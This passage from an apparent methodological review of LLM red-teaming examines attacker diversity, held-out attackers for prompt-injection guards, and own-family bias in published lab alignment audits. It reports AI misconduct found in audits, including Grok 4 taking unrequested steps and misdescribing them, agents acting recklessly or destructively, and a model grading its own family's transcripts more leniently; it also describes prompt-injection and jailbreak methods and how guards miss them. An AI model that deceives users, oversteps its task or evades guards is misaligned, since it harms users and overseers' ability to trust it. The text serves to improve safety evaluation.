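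A pool can also be varied even if each method in it is narrow. MML, a method that uses images, succeeded 75% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 4.5% of the time against GPT-5.2. Mousetrap never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. An evaluator using only MML would conclude that Claude Haiku 4.5 was very weak and GPT-5.2 very strong, while an evaluator using only Mousetrap would conclude the opposite. Using both methods would reveal serious weaknesses in both targets.

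Overall success rates can't show how much coverage a second method adds. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, EvoSynth succeeded on 74% of requests and MML on 75%, so together they could cover anywhere from 75%, if they succeeded on almost the same requests, to 100%. The study also provides no evidence about attacker model families, because every method that needed a text-writing attacker used DeepSeek-V3.2.

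### Training for success narrows an attacker

Training an attacker can raise its success rate while reducing the variety of its attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together and found that the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Existing remedies, which mostly encourage variety in individual words, did not help.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reproduced this with a Qwen2.5 14B attacker and a small Phi-4 defender. Tava measured the average distance between attacks written for the same request. After 24 rounds of attacker training, that distance was 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting value in three separate runs, while success on the first attempt rose from almost zero to 85%, 58% and 77%.

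Attacks also got longer during training, and longer attacks tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs had kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their variety. The mix of strategies also changed, with hypothetical or fictional framings rising from none of the attacker's 20 successes before training to 63% of its successes by the end.

An evaluator relying on the usual success rate would have missed this and seen only improvement, because all three attackers reached 100% on the 26 test requests with eight attempts per request.

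A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested whether the attacker narrows because the defender learns to block its other approaches. It compared three versions of the training:

| Training | Spread kept after 12 rounds | Spread kept after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both learn | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender never changes | 0.496 | 0.519 |
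| Both learn, attacker at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker's range of attacks narrowed even when the defender never changed, so a changing defender isn't necessary for narrowing to occur. Tava points to the reward, which counted only success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, and training didn't reward the attacker for trying anything different.

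A changing defender may delay the narrowing, but this is less certain because Tava ran each version only once. The first two versions were identical until the defender's first update, yet their spreads already differed by then. The slower attacker kept more variety partly because it had learned less. Its final attacks succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 84% when both models learned at full speed.

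The attacker also abandoned approaches that still worked. Late in training, more than 80% of the first version's attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, but those with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time. For an evaluator who wants coverage, a 10-point higher success rate does not justify losing those alternatives.

Several saved versions of one attacker might therefore make a better pool than its final version alone, though nobody seems to have tested such a pool. After eight rounds, the first version's attacker already succeeded on 92% of requests within eight attempts, and its attacks were slightly more varied than before training.

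*Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests rewarding new strategies, giving the attacker several sets of instructions during training, or training it against a varied group of defenders. Early experiments with GPT-Red support the last idea, since it used a narrower range of strategies when it faced a single defender. Wallace and colleagues report that the final GPT-Red produces very different attacks even in the same scenario, but they base this on reading the attacks rather than measuring their variety. They also note that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

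### Changing the instructions or the technique

An evaluator can make one attacker search more widely by changing what it is told to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote them to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, followed each version against five Mistral and GLM models. These were the success rates:

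| Kind of harm | Named in general terms | Narrower type named | Specific example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions helped the attacker only for psychological harm, and only at the most specific level. Against GLM-5.2, general instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and specific ones about 5%, probably because naming a dangerous goal triggered refusals. An evaluator who used only specific instructions would have judged the model to be safer.

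A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. The study concludes that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't mention. The comparison may overstate the relative effect of the instructions, though, because the targets were five models from two families, which probably differ less than the models an evaluator would want to compare.

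Instructions that included examples succeeded more often (21.7% against 14.4%), and those that defined the harm succeeded less often (15.1% against 18.7%). These results are weaker evidence because the researchers didn't add or remove the examples and definitions themselves, and the five original exercises differed in many other ways. The main patterns reappeared when a much stronger model wrote the attacks.

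Telling an attacker which technique to use can have a larger effect. *AutoPI* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 40% of scenarios when an attacker had 150 attempts and could choose its own approach. It failed in 64% when the attacker had to use a single technique, imitating the structure of a conversation. The first attacker could have used that technique too, so it must have either not tried it or stopped using it too soon. Assigning each attacker in the pool a different technique would guard against this.

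Varied prompts also seem to help audits. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator's most effective tools used other models to write diverse prompts for the target. These tools could also have helped for other reasons, such as better-written prompts.

### What to vary first

The evidence favours varying the attack technique first. In *OpenRT*, changing the technique raised the success rate against GPT-5.2 from near zero to almost 100% with the same helper model. The attacker's instructions are the next thing to vary, because new ones take little effort to write and determine which harms the attacker looks for. An evaluator who uses a trained attacker can then add an untrained model, or an earlier version of the trained one, to recover approaches that the attacker lost in training.

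Changing the model family is a lower priority than these, mainly because the benefit is less predictable. The four best code reviewers came from four developers and still missed many of the same flaws. A new family is most useful when the attacker is also strong, since a weak attacker from a new family may add less than another run of the best attacker.

This order is provisional because it combines results from different targets and measures, and no study has varied all four in one experiment. It also applies only to failures that somebody can describe. New instructions won't lead an attacker to a mistake that neither the attacker nor the person writing the instructions recognises as one. A model with different training might find such a mistake, so a pool should include at least one strong attacker from outside the target's family, even if it adds little on average.

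### Choosing members by what they add

An evaluator can choose a pool from pilot results instead of guessing which attackers will differ:

1. Run every candidate at least twice on the same cases, with the same judge and number of attempts.
2. Record which failures each run found, and group near-identical ones together.
3. Start with the candidate that found the most.
4. Add the candidate that found the most failures not yet in the pool, and repeat.
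5. Stop when the best remaining candidate adds no more than another run of a current member.

An attacker's added value can only fall as the pool grows, because each new member leaves fewer failures to find. A standard result in optimisation therefore guarantees that this procedure finds at least 63% as many of the pilot failures as the best possible pool of the same size, and it usually does much better. A specialist that refuses whole subjects will have a low success rate, but the procedure can still add it to the pool if it finds new failures in the subjects it accepts.

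The pilot will overstate how much the chosen members add, because some of them will have been chosen because of lucky results. Measuring the finished pool on fresh cases corrects for this. Only tests on targets with known faults, such as the AuditBench models, can show which faults every candidate missed.

No study supports a specific number of attackers. In the beta-binomial example, a pool needs four independent attackers to miss no more than 5% of failures, but seven if the correlation is 0.26 and twelve if it is 0.36. If the attackers share a blind spot that covers 19% of failures, no number is enough. The software studies also differ on how many are needed, since two models found almost everything that a larger group could in *ExploitGym*, while eight still missed 23 known flaws in the code-review test. Evaluators can make a pool of any size easier to interpret by reporting how many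 failures its last member added and how many a rerun would have added instead.

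## What held-out attackers show

A test or a defence may work well only against the attackers that shaped it. To check for this, researchers can keep one attacker out of the building process and use it only for the final test. Few published studies do so. Most hold out an attack method, a target or a set of test cases instead, and each choice answers a different question:

| Held-out part | What the final test measures |
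|---|---|
| Attacker model | Whether the result holds when a different model writes the attacks |
| Attack method | Whether it holds when the attacks use an unfamiliar technique |
| Target | Whether it holds for a model that played no part in developing the attacks |
| Test case | Whether it holds for new requests, goals or settings |

Much of the evidence comes from guards, separate models that screen material before it reaches the target and block anything that looks like an attack. Researchers who train their own guard know which attacks it was trained on, so they can change one factor and count how many more attacks the guard misses.

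### A guard trained on Claude's attacks

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested prompt injection against AI agents that work with business software. Its 215 scenarios cover 24services, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each one, a user makes an ordinary request and the attacker plants text in a message or record that the agent will read. A successful attack might make the agent send a summary to the wrong person. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks, with up to five attempts per scenario, and also judged the results.

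The researchers then trained a small guard to read whatever the services return to the agent. They used 660 pieces of poisoned data, all written by Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 3,070 harmless ones, with some of each set aside for testing. They tested the guard under several kinds of change:

| What was new to the guard | Poisoned items tested | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four services | 133 | 99.2% |
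| Attacks by Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 90.0% |
| Attacks by GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 85.5% |
| Attacks planted in one service to cause harm in another | 220 | 88.2% |
| One type of attack (three retrained guards) | 146 to 338 | 81.7% to 88.6% |

New services made almost no difference to the guard, which missed one item in 133. Its miss rate rose from 0.8% to 10.0% when the new attacker was Gemini 3 Flash, and to 14.5% when it was GPT-5.4-mini. A test that held out only the services would have made the guard look nearly perfect.

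If we treat every item as independent, misses increase by 9 percentage points for Gemini (95% interval 3 to 16) and 14 for GPT (9 to 18). The true intervals are wider, because the 269 GPT items came from at most 96 scenarios and items from the same scenario tend to be alike. Even if the GPT items carried only as much information as 96 independent items, the increase for GPT would still be clearly above zero. The difference between the two new attackers could easily be due to chance.

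Dingeto and Leeney interpret the modest drop as a sign that the guard responds more to an attack's content than to its author's style. The last row of the table only partly supports this. When they removed one type of attack from training, the retrained guard missed 11% to 18% of attacks of that type. Some of those misses may be due to the smaller training set, since the type with the most misses made up more than half of the 660 attacks.

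#### Different samples for different attackers

Neither the choice of services nor the mix of attacks explains the guard's extra misses against new attackers, because both should have made that test easier than the main one. The main test used four services that were new to the guard, while the test of new attackers used 96 scenarios from all 24 services, 20 of which had appeared in training. The hardest type of attack for the guard made up 57% of the items in the main test but only 23% of the scenarios in the test of new attackers.

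Another result suggests that the main test was unusually easy. When the researchers ran the guard live on the full set of scenarios, between 10.4% and 11.0% of the attacks that had worked without it still worked. The attacker had three attempts at each scenario, so if each attempt delivered one poisoned item and the guard missed only 0.8% of them, attacks should have succeeded in at most about 2% of scenarios. The guard therefore probably missed a larger share of the familiar attackers' poisoned items on the full set than on the four services, although some attacks may have arrived in very short items, which the detection figures exclude.

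So part of the apparent attacker effect could be a difference between samples. Measuring how many of Haiku's attacks the guard catches in the same 96 scenarios would show whether it is. Dingeto and Leeney ran Haiku on those scenarios for other checks but don't report that figure.

The live test also shows that testing a guard on different targets can reveal little about how it would handle different attackers. The guard lowered attack success by 76 points for Haiku, 75 for GPT-5.4-mini and 77 for Gemini 3 Flash. These similar results are unsurprising because the guard screened the same kind of attack for every target. None of the attackers could adapt to the guard, because the researchers replayed attacks that had worked without it. An attacker that learned from being blocked might do better.

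### A test filtered by one of its targets

Without the guard, attacks succeeded in 79.5% of scenarios against Haiku 4.5 and 32.1% against Sonnet 4.6. Dingeto and Leeney attribute this gap mainly to safety training. The way they chose the scenarios weakens that comparison.

The benchmark includes only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku had already succeeded at least partly. This filter reduced 1,731 candidate scenarios to 648. A limit of five scenarios for each combination of service and attack type reduced those to 258, of which 215 ran before the time limit.

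Suppose Sonnet, like Haiku, failed in 37% of the candidates (648 of 1,731), but its failures were unrelated to Haiku's. In the filtered set, Sonnet would still fail 37% of the time, while Haiku would fail again in most scenarios. The scores would resemble the published ones even though the two models were equally safe.

That example is extreme. Models tend to fail in some of the same scenarios, and many of the rejected candidates were faulty, such as those that named software tools that don't exist. The filter didn't use any of the six GPT and Gemini targets, and Sonnet also scored far below their range of 63.7% to 81.4%. Sonnet is probably more resistant than Haiku, but by less than the 47-point gap suggests.

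Because Haiku also wrote every attack in this comparison, the results can't show whether Sonnet resists attacks in general or only those from a related model. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote attacks for 96 of the scenarios, but the study reports only how many of those attacks the guard caught, not how often the target failed.

#### Checking Haiku's verdicts

Haiku was attacker, target and judge in some runs, so Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 judge 178 attempts from those runs again. The two judges agreed 92.1% of the time on whether harm had occurred. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.842. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 judged the attempt harmful and Haiku did not. The share of attempts judged harmful was 52% with Haiku and 56% with GPT-5.4.

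The researchers conclude that Haiku was not inflating the results in its own favour. This is true of Haiku as an attacker, since a judge that favoured its own attacks would have counted too many successes. But a judge that favoured itself as a target would overlook its own failures, and most of the disagreements fit this pattern. We can't tell whether Haiku was especially lenient towards itself unless GPT-5.4 also judges attempts against other targets.

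### Unfamiliar attack methods

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard against an attacker that keeps adding to its collection of strategies. They excluded some families of attack method from the training of both. For the final test, they applied 30 strategies from those families to 100 new harmful requests and counted how many of the disguised requests each guard accepted as safe:

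| Guard | Unfamiliar attacks accepted |
|---|---|
| Early version, when the attacker had 50 strategies | 54% |
| Final version, attacker kept to 50 strategies | 49% |
| Final version, attacker added strategies without learning from the guard | 38% |
| Final version, attacker added strategies and learned from the guard | 26% |

Training against a changing attacker helped the guard detect attacks that used methods it had never seen. The best guard still missed about a quarter of these attacks, compared with an average of 5% of harmful prompts on nine public benchmarks. The benchmarks include plain requests that are easier to recognise, so the unfamiliar methods don't explain the whole difference.

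Qi and colleagues list only one attacker model, the small open model Mistral 7B, for both training and testing. Their results therefore can't show whether the guard would catch familiar strategies in another model's wording. The held-out attacks were also a fixed set that didn't adapt to the guard.

In some studies, defences perform almost as well against attack methods they weren't trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a guard on three of four families of attack and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. The guard caught at least 99.9% of the attacks each time. All four families try to make a system reveal its hidden instructions, so they may look alike. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same collection, so a guard could score well by learning to recognise that collection and flagging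 everything else.

*CoDeL* (2026) reports an intermediate result with stronger attacks. It trained a defence on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, then tested it against two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, less often than against any of the rival defences. But both sets build on AgentDojo, so the result doesn't show how well the defence handles new kinds of task.

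A new method can even reverse a ranking. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested the same safeguards against a genetic search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines prompts, and against an attacker driven by a language model:

| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

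An evaluator who ran only the genetic search would keep the guard and discard the instructions. The search tried a median of 720 candidates per request, compared with 24 for the language model, and this difference probably explains much of the search's success against the instructions. It can't explain the guard's result, because the language model did better there with far fewer attempts.

### New targets

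In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) held out target models. They ran published attack methods on four small open development models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. From the resulting prompts, they selected the 500 that worked on the most development models and used them as a fixed test for other models.

The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten held-out models, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool. In a wider comparison, 10 of 13 held-out models failed more often than the development models' average. The attacks that Hofer and colleagues optimised on a single Qwen model barely worked outside the Qwen family. Selecting ordinary-language prompts that succeed against several models seems to avoid much of this transfer problem.

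The researchers also checked whether the test was harder on relatives of the development models. They removed one family from development, rebuilt the test and ran it again on other members of that family:

| Family removed | Held-out model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with extra safety training | 7.0% | 5.6% |
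| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

All four rates fell, which is consistent with a shared family making the prompts slightly more effective. But the changes are small enough to be chance, and the test is also somewhat weaker with fewer development models. Three of the four models were failing so often that a family effect would have been hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of significant bias, which fairly describes these figures.

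The ranking of the ten target models was also stable. Removing a family changed the order of two or three of the 45 pairs of models, and rebuilding the test from entirely different prompts changed the order of four. But all these versions used the same collection of attack methods, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold with an unfamiliar attacker.

Prompts that work on almost every model are less useful for comparing models. With randomly picked prompts, 86.7% of pairs of targets had success rates whose 95% intervals didn't overlap, compared with 71.1% for the most effective prompts.

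### New prompts and new goals

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten published guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Accuracy fell for every guard in the comparison. These three show the range:

| Guard | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
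| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 points |

The guard that came first on public prompts ranked near the middle on new ones. But 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, while the public set also includes about 500 harmless ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B accepts nearly everything, so it does well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Its 26-point fall therefore comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

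Qwen3Guard's performance still falls after the same correction, since it caught roughly 90% of harmful public prompts and about a third of the new ones. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public collections but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. Young also wrote the new prompts, using business and research settings expected to fool guards. The author, the method and the cases all changed at once, which makes the cause of the fall harder to establish. Accuracy on the new set also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

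*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) isolates one of these changes more cleanly. It used 18 datasets to train detectors of malicious prompts, then tested them both on new prompts from datasets they had trained on and on prompts from a dataset left out of training. The detectors scored 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on the familiar datasets in AUC, the chance (here as a percentage) that a detector gives a malicious prompt a higher score than a harmless one. A detector can learn to recognise where a prompt came from instead of what makes it dangerous, and a simple classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. The drop in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points depending on which dataset was left out, so a test that left out only one could have shown a small drop or a large one.

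Attackers have the same difficulty with new cases. The trained attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* lost much of its advantage on new goals. The untrained model also did worse on them, so it is fairer to compare how much training helped on each set of goals. Training multiplied the odds of success by about 11 on familiar goals but only 1.6 on new ones.

The measure of success also changed, from a language model's judgment for the familiar goals to fixed software checks for the new ones. On some new goals, every attacker scored zero because the software that prepared the instructions had altered the goal so that it no longer matched the checks. These faults could have hidden part of what the attacker had learned.

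The main attacker was chosen by its results on familiar goals. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B as the target, did better on the new goals, succeeding 37.8% of the time compared with 29%. Selecting an attacker on familiar goals can therefore miss the one that generalises best.

### Measuring the effect of a new attacker

A better test would change the attacker family and keep everything else the same. For a guard, researchers could proceed as follows:

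1. Have models from several families write attacks for the same cases, against the same targets and with the same number of attempts.
2. Set some of the cases aside for testing.
3. Choose one family to hold out. Train one guard on attacks from every family and another on attacks from every family except that one, with equal numbers of attacks.
4. Test both guards on the held-out family's attacks in the cases set aside.
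5. Repeat with each family in turn, and report the gap between the two guards each time.

Both guards face identical attacks in step 4, so one family's attacks being harder to detect can't explain the gap. Dingeto and Leeney tested one guard on different families' attacks, so GPT-5.4-mini's attacks may be harder for any guard to detect. Testing a guard trained on GPT attacks against Claude's would help settle this, for the same reason that a crossed design needs at least two attackers and two targets.

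The same rotation works for a test that compares targets. Researchers could select scenarios using all but one attacker family, then run the held-out family on those scenarios and see whether the targets keep the same ranking. They would also need to select the scenarios without using any of the targets being compared, a condition AgentRedBench did not meet.

The gap needs an interval that reflects the paired design. Suppose there are *n* test cases with one attack each. If the guard that trained on the held-out family catches *b* attacks that the other misses, and misses *c* that the other catches, then

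gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

With 200 cases, *b* = 24 and *c* = 4, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points. If a case produces several attacks, researchers should calculate the interval by resampling whole cases, because treating each attack as independent makes the interval too narrow.

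That interval applies to one held-out family. An interval for new attackers in general also has to account for differences between families. Suppose four families give gaps of 4, 7, 10 and 15 points. The average is 9, but with four families the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 16.5 points. More cases per family would do little to narrow it.

Researchers also need to settle every other choice before they look at the held-out results. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured the effect of breaking this rule when evaluating routers, programs that send each request to one of several models. Evaluators usually compare a router with the best single model. Choosing that model by its test results made it look safer than it was, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when the training and test requests came from the same categories, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test categories were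 new. Someone who trains several guards and reports whichever did best against the held-out attacker would introduce the same kind of bias.

A held-out set also loses its value once developers have seen it. Dingeto and Leeney keep their scenarios private and run outside systems on them by request. They withhold detailed results for about a fifth of the scenarios and replace those scenarios at each major version. An evaluator could rotate the attacker family on the same schedule.

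## Auditors and judges in published laboratory audits

Some developers publish audits that compare their own models with rivals'. The choice of auditor matters especially in these audits because the developer has a stake in the result and may also have built the auditor.

Anthropic published a comparison of this kind with Petri 2.0 in January 2026. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each tested every target once on each of 181 scenarios, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) then scored every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per target.

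Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, with little difference between them. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking a step nobody had requested and then misdescribing it. The two best models came from the two developers that supplied the auditors. These models may have been the safest, but the same pattern would appear if auditors found fewer failures in models from their own family.

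### What averaging over two auditors does

Averaging over a Claude auditor and a GPT auditor halves an own-family effect without removing it. Suppose that sharing a family changes a score by *f*. A Claude target's score includes *f* when the auditor is Claude but not when the auditor is GPT, so its average includes *f*/2. The same is true of a GPT target. Gemini and Grok targets have no relative among the auditors, so their averages include nothing. The differences between published averages are then:

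Claude − Gemini = difference in general weakness + *f*/2

Claude − GPT = difference in general weakness + (*f*<sub>Claude</sub> − *f*<sub>GPT</sub>)/2

The effect cancels out in a comparison of Claude and GPT only if it is equally large in both families. If auditors find less misbehavior in models from their own family, *f* is negative, and both families look safer than they should compared with Gemini and Grok.

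These invented scores, where lower is better, show how much this could matter:

| Target | Claude auditor | GPT auditor | Average | Average without own-family effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Gemini | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The Gemini target is unrelated to both auditors, so its two scores show that the Claude auditor generally gives scores 0.02 higher than the GPT auditor does. Without an own-family effect, the Claude auditor would have given the Claude target 0.22, but it gave 0.12. By the same reasoning, the GPT auditor would have given the GPT target 0.20, but it gave 0.14. Removing both effects shrinks Claude's lead over Gemini from 0.07 to 0.02.

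Leaving out the same-family audits would be simpler, but it would make the Claude target appear slightly safer than the GPT target because the Claude target faced the weaker auditor. The only remaining results would be 0.20 for the Claude target, from the GPT auditor, and 0.22 for the GPT target, from the Claude auditor.

Adding scenarios would not change *f*/2, but adding auditors from other families would reduce it to *f*/3 with three auditors and *f*/4 with four. If every target's family supplied one auditor, each target's average would include the same share of *f*, so the effect would cancel from all the comparisons if it were the same size in every family.

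#### The missing breakdown

Anthropic published only averages over both auditors and all three judges, so readers can't repeat the calculation in the example. The audit did produce all the data the calculation requires, including results for unrelated targets that could serve as a baseline.

An estimate from any single pair of targets would be rough. If scores on individual transcripts had a standard deviation of 0.2, each average over 181 transcripts would have a standard error of about 0.015. The own-family effect combines four such averages, so its standard error would be about 0.03, and only effects larger than about 0.06 would be distinguishable from noise. Using several targets from each family would improve the estimate.

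Breaking the results down by auditor would not settle every comparison. Anthropic turned off reasoning mode for its own and OpenAI's models to draw out more varied behaviour. These were also the targets that shared a developer with an auditor, so any effect of the setting would look like a difference in general weakness between them and the rest.

Petri 2.0 also introduced a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Among Claude models, the classifier and revised scenarios together cut remarks about being tested by a median of 47%. But they also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some targets missed them. The classifier might make different auditors behave more alike, or it might affect them unequally. Separate results for each auditor would be needed to tell.

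### Who audited whom

Anthropic's main audits of new Claude models rely on auditors from the same family. The results appear in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models:

| Audit | Auditors | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0 comparison, January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, main audit, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview | Each auditor judged its own audits |
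| Claude Mythos Preview, comparison with rivals, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, main audit, September 2026 | Two versions of Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Before April 2026, Anthropic always used an earlier Claude model with reduced safeguards as the auditor, so that a new model would not grade its own behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview complicated this policy because it was a far more effective auditor than its predecessors, drawing out more concerning behaviour in more realistic scenarios. Using an older model would have kept the auditor more independent of the target but made the test weaker.

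Anthropic ran the audit twice on about 1,150 scenarios, once with Opus 4.6 as auditor and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The choice of model changed the particular findings but not the overall trends. There was no measure on which Mythos Preview was significantly worse than an earlier model under one auditor and significantly better under the other. Anthropic concluded that there was no sign of self-favouring bias.

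That check would catch only a complete reversal. The result would still have passed if Mythos Preview had a large lead over an earlier model when it audited itself and no lead when Opus 4.6 was the auditor. Each auditor also judged its own transcripts, so a difference between the two runs could come from the auditing or the judging. Anthropic reported the scores as averages over both runs.

The two runs could still reveal an own-model effect, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were both auditors and targets. Separate scores for each run would give all four auditor-target combinations needed for the interaction calculation, although Opus 4.6's reduced safeguards as an auditor would complicate the comparison. The runs couldn't reveal an own-family effect, because both auditors and all the targets were Claude models.

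To compare Mythos Preview with rival models, Anthropic returned to the Petri 2.0 setup of one Claude auditor, one GPT auditor and three judges. Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. The scores were again averages, and they came from a significantly earlier version of the model.

The main audit also reused real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or early versions of Mythos Preview had acted recklessly. Anthropic warns that a new model that behaved equally badly, but in different situations, would look safer on this material. In a separate test, Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 regardless of which model the sessions came from, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the source model. This resembles the problem with attacks refined on a single source model.

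#### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a larger audit, with about 4,100 sessions per target. The auditors were Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards, called "helpful-only". Mythos 5 was also the judge.

Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The comparison with Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because both auditors were versions of that model. Its score therefore includes any effect of a model auditing itself, while the other two scores include only effects of auditing a model from the same family. If Mythos 5 overlooks its own faults, the audit made it look too safe and understated the improvement. If it is especially good at finding them, the audit overstated the improvement.

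Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in this audit, including unrealistic scenarios, very long tasks, work alongside other models and languages other than English. The auditor's model family is not on the list. Anthropic also had Mythos 5, which was both the auditor and the judge, review a draft of the alignment assessment. Its review pointed out that the list omitted some known gaps, such as thin coverage of rare but serious behaviours.

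In another test, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It wasn't a judge in this audit, but the finding matters if Anthropic makes it one later. Equal leniency towards every Claude model wouldn't affect comparisons among them, but it would favour them in comparisons with rivals.

#### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Testing by a competitor removes one conflict of interest, but the exercise didn't vary the auditor while keeping the rest of the test the same.

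In Anthropic's half of its joint exercise with OpenAI, agents built on Claude audited both companies' models, according to the summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Researchers also relied heavily on Claude models for scoring. With only Claude auditors, the Claude targets' average scores would include the full effect of being audited by a model from their own family, instead of the half they would include if Claude ran only half the audits.

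OpenAI's o3 looked better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse much more readily than the Claude models did. Any bias towards Claude therefore wasn't strong enough to put it ahead of every rival, but it could still have changed the size of the gaps. Most tests also used a software setup that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which might have disadvantaged its reasoning models.

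OpenAI's half included tests with no auditor model. In one, OpenAI (2025) took conversations that human testers had developed against particular OpenAI models and replayed the user messages to other models. The test measured whether a model keeps to its system instructions when a user pushes against them. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3. OpenAI said this was expected, because the testers had looked for weaknesses in its own models, and warned that the comparison was not like for like.

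The exchange therefore varied the tests, the method of finding failures and the graders together. The companies could have measured the auditor's effect by running a GPT auditor on Anthropic's scenarios, with the same Claude and GPT targets and the same judges.

### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs now controls development of the public tool, including its standard scenarios and scoring rules. The forum post *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* quotes documentation that describes Petri as a collaboration with the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

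This makes it harder for a developer to shape the public test around its own models' strengths. Anthropic still has some influence because Petri builds on its alignment team's work and ideas about what to look for. New owners can gradually reduce this influence by adding scenarios and measures from elsewhere.

Petri's independent ownership doesn't make the auditor model independent. Whoever runs Petri chooses the auditor and the judges, so a developer could use its own models in every role. Most of the capable models an outsider might choose also come from the companies whose models are being compared.

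Outsiders also have a worse choice of auditors. Anthropic can use versions of Claude without the usual safeguards, while most other researchers have to use the public versions. Public models may refuse to carry out an audit, as GPT-5.6 sometimes did for Slater and colleagues. For the 2025 exchange, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with testing. A similar agreement could give independent evaluators access to less restricted auditors.

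The main audits in Anthropic's system cards also remain outside Meridian Labs' control. They use an internal system that resembles Petri 2.0 but has many of its own scenarios and measures. Anthropic keeps most of this system private so that the scenarios don't enter the training data of future models, which might then recognise the test. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents anyone outside Anthropic from repeating the audit with a different auditor.

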